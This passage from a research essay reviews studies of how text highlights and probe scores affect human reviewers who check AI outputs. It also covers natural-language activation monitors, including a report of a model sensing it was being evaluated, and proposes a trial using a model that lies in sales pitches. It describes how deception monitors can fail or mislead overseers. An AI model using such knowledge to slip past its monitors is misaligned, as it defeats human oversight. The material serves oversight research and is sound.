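If a reviewer catches 0.5 of the falsehoods by normal reading (u), the highlights mark 0.6 of them (h), and the reviewer relies on the highlights 0.8 of the time (f), highlights raise the share caught from 0.5 to 0.58. If the same reviewer moves on to text where the highlights mark only 0.3 of the falsehoods, the share drops to 0.34, well below the 0.5 from normal reading. Convincing highlights raise f without raising h. A probe that has learned a cue merely correlated with falsehood may do well in testing but badly later, when reviewers already trust its highlights.

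Studies that show probe highlights to people are scarce, so the evidence on f comes mostly from highlights that researchers made in other ways.

### Highlights and trust in the verdict

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had made up the rest. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word was 87% accurate on the task. Lai and Tan tested several interfaces, each with 80 people who judged 20 reviews apiece:

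| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and a heat-map | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heat-map coloured the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether they pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Without the verdict, the heat-map raised accuracy only slightly above guessing.

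The colours seem to have worked largely by making people more likely to follow the classifier. People followed its verdict 78.7% of the time with the heat-map and 73.4% of the time when the software coloured random words instead, both significantly more often than when they saw the verdict alone. Because the classifier was right far more often than unaided people, following it more often was bound to raise their accuracy.

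The real heat-map had an advantage of about five percentage points over the random one, so the choice of highlighted words helped people somewhat. However, the real heat-map did not clearly help them spot the classifier's mistakes. People followed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones in every version that showed a verdict, but among the versions with heat-maps, the difference was statistically significant only for the random one. The classifier made few mistakes, which limits what this comparison can show.

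In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following the AI gave no advantage. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with the AI's reasons highlighted in the text. The third used logic questions from a law school entrance test, with written explanations because highlights could not express the reasoning. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

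On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the verdict reached 88%. On the other tasks, explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether or not it was right, so losses on its mistakes offset gains on its correct answers. Book reviews were a partial exception. Highlights improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes and had learned to rely on the AI less.

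One of the researchers chose short, convincing phrases to highlight by hand, but people did no better with these than with automatic highlights. In a pilot study, colouring the evidence for both possible answers reduced over-reliance somewhat. Bansal and colleagues then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, which made people less likely to agree with its doubtful answers but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

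### Faster reviews and more missed errors

There is better evidence that highlights save time. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers classified texts, for example by deciding whether a paper's abstract described a study of older adults. The researchers varied the share of texts with useful highlights from 0% to 100% and compared these conditions with plain text. Highlights reduced effort but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it.

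*HoT* (2025) reports the same trade-off for people who check a language model's answers. In highlighted chain of thought (HoT), the model highlights the facts from the question that its answer uses. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with or without these highlights. Those with highlights took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 but missed more of the wrong answers.

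The colours in that study marked supporting facts, which may make an answer look well supported, whereas a probe highlight is meant as a warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a closer equivalent with 192 people who answered medical questions with the help of a language model. One group saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. All participants could also search the web.

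These warnings made people agree with the model in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% without any uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Language models are often confident in their wrong answers, so many false words may have stayed pale and looked reliable.

| Study | Correct answers accepted, without highlights | With highlights | Wrong answers rejected, without highlights | With highlights |
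|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | 78.8% | 84.5% | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 82.7% | 88.6% | 48.3% | 42.7% |

Whether the trade-off in the first row is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Highlights raise reviewers' accuracy by 5.7 points on correct answers and lower it by 17.4 on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Most models are that accurate on most tasks, so *HoT* estimates a net benefit on realistic data.

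For oversight, however, overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that reviewers judge them as accurately as the students did. Highlights would raise the share of correct judgements from 78% to 83%, because reviewers would reject fewer correct answers. But reviewers would also accept 23 wrong answers instead of 14. These rates are rough, because each group had only about 30 students and individuals differed widely, but the evidence for the loss on wrong answers is stronger than for the gain on correct ones.

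### How people read the colours

Even a highlight on the right word can mislead if people misjudge how strong it is. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with randomly coloured words. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

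Colour had the largest effect on the ratings, but several irrelevant features also affected them. Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Emotionally strong words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people's own views of what should matter influenced their ratings. The effect of word length appeared again when 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task.

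One participant gave a red full stop a middling rating of 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Readers may therefore discount a probe highlight on a full stop even when the highlight is faithful.

People also judged a colour against the other colours in the sentence. Bajwa and Poesio's heat-maps rescale the scores within each text, so judging colours this way could make a weak score look alarming when the rest of the reply is pale.

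Readers also judge a word's importance partly by the colours of its neighbours. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. The pattern was somewhat different with colours from a real explanation method. Probes often give the tokens of an invented name very different scores, so a reader may not see which part scored highest.

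These experiments measured how people read highlights, but did not test whether highlights helped them find more errors. They do suggest some remedies. When Schuff and colleagues replaced colours with small bars, word length no longer affected the ratings. Colouring whole phrases instead of tokens would avoid some of the problems with neighbouring tokens, but would hide which token in the phrase scored highest.

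A language model reviewer can receive the scores as numbers, which avoids the distortions that come from showing them as colour and area. If a monitor does better on Parrack and colleagues' benchmark when given a deception probe's token-level scores, those scores are useful to it, but the benefit might come from their overall level rather than from which words score high.

### Text in place of colours

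Highlights can show reviewers where to look, but not what the model was representing there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns an activation into a few lines of English. One adapted copy of the model describes the activation, and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

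Such a description can reveal things that a falsity probe was not trained to detect. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, even when it had not said so. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, though. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what that activation does. For example, if the first copy always wrote "Madrid" for activations about London, and the second copy learned to read "Madrid" as London, those activations would be rebuilt perfectly from false descriptions. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*,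 proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that someone who reads the descriptions at face value will learn the truth.

Šekrst and Geld also question the report that the model was aware of being evaluated. Researchers tested this by making prompts more realistic and by steering the model, and the descriptions changed as expected. But an activation that reflected only how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a probe for falsity detects falsity or a property that accompanies it.

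The errors matter in practice. Denamganaï gave model judges several short accounts of a conversation, only one of which was true, and measured how well they ranked the true one first. A score of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Judges who read the descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, while judges who read the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%.

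In a second test, the task was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So a probe trained on labelled examples for a specific question can find information that a general description leaves out.

Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from such descriptions by changing each claim and rebuilding the activation. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of claims. That is a lower bound, because the test also missed much information the activation was known to contain. Dingeto then used probes to check the descriptions. In a small model given extra training to keep certain content easy to read, a probe scored true claims above false ones with an AUROC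 of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without that training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic needs ways to monitor activations because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some of the monitors it runs already rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A false description may also do more harm than a misplaced colour, because a reviewer loses only a little time checking a wrongly coloured sentence but may have no way to check a fluent, false account of the model's reasoning.

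### A trial with four kinds of highlight

A trial could test whether probe highlights help reviewers and whether the help depends on information from the activations. Suppose that a model reads a product's data sheet and writes a sales pitch with ten claims. In half of the pitches, it misstates one claim to make the sale. Reviewers see only the pitch and may check two claims against the data sheet, so checking at random would find 20% of the lies. The researchers assign each reviewer to one of four groups:

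- **True highlights** show the token scores of a deception probe.
- **Shuffled highlights** have the same colours in the wrong places.
- **Text-only highlights** come from a classifier that had the same labels as the probe but sees only the pitch.
- **No highlights** leaves the text plain.

All four groups should see the probe's overall verdict, so that only the highlights differ. The researchers should also state the probe's error rate as a count. Lai and Tan found that people followed a classifier more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing, but that adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

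The shuffled highlights need to look plausible, because reviewers would quickly learn to ignore colours on words like "the". Moving the colour from each highlighted phrase to a similar phrase in another claim would keep them plausible and preserve the effects of word length and neighbouring words. The text-only highlights should have about as much colour as the others.

The invented results below give the share of lies that each group finds:

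| Group | The probe's colours are no guide | The text is enough | The activations add information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shuffled highlights | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Text-only highlights | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| True highlights | 20% | 45% | 50% |

The gap between true and shuffled highlights measures the value of highlighting the right place, while the gap between true and text-only highlights measures what the activations add. If reviewers do worse with shuffled highlights than with none, misplaced highlights draw them away from lies they would otherwise have found. The researchers should also count how often reviewers approve a pitch whose lie was in an unhighlighted claim, since an average improvement could hide these cases.

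Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups takes about 400 judgements per group if the judgements are independent. If each reviewer judges eight lies, and judgements by the same reviewer have the correlation of 0.20 that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed in planning their study, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.20, or 2.4. Each group then needs about 960 judgements from 120 reviewers, so four groups need 480 reviewers. Model reviewers would cost less, but their results might not apply to people.

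None of these results would establish faithfulness. In the middle column, the probe and the text-only classifier might colour the same claims for different reasons, and the probe's colours could still reflect what the model represents. In the last column, the activations supply useful information, but that information could be a trace of the model's sales role rather than a representation of falsity. To test faithfulness, the researchers would need to run the swap test on each pitch separately, without reviewers. They could then measure how much more true highlights help reviewers than shuffled ones do, both on pitches that pass the test and on pitches that fail it. A similar difference in both groups would support the pragmatic argument.

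The trial should then be repeated with a kind of lie absent from the probe's training data, such as an invented job offer in a salary negotiation. The same reviewers should take part, because they will have learned how far to trust the colours. If the highlights miss most of these lies and reviewers still check only the coloured claims, those given true highlights could find fewer lies than those given plain text.
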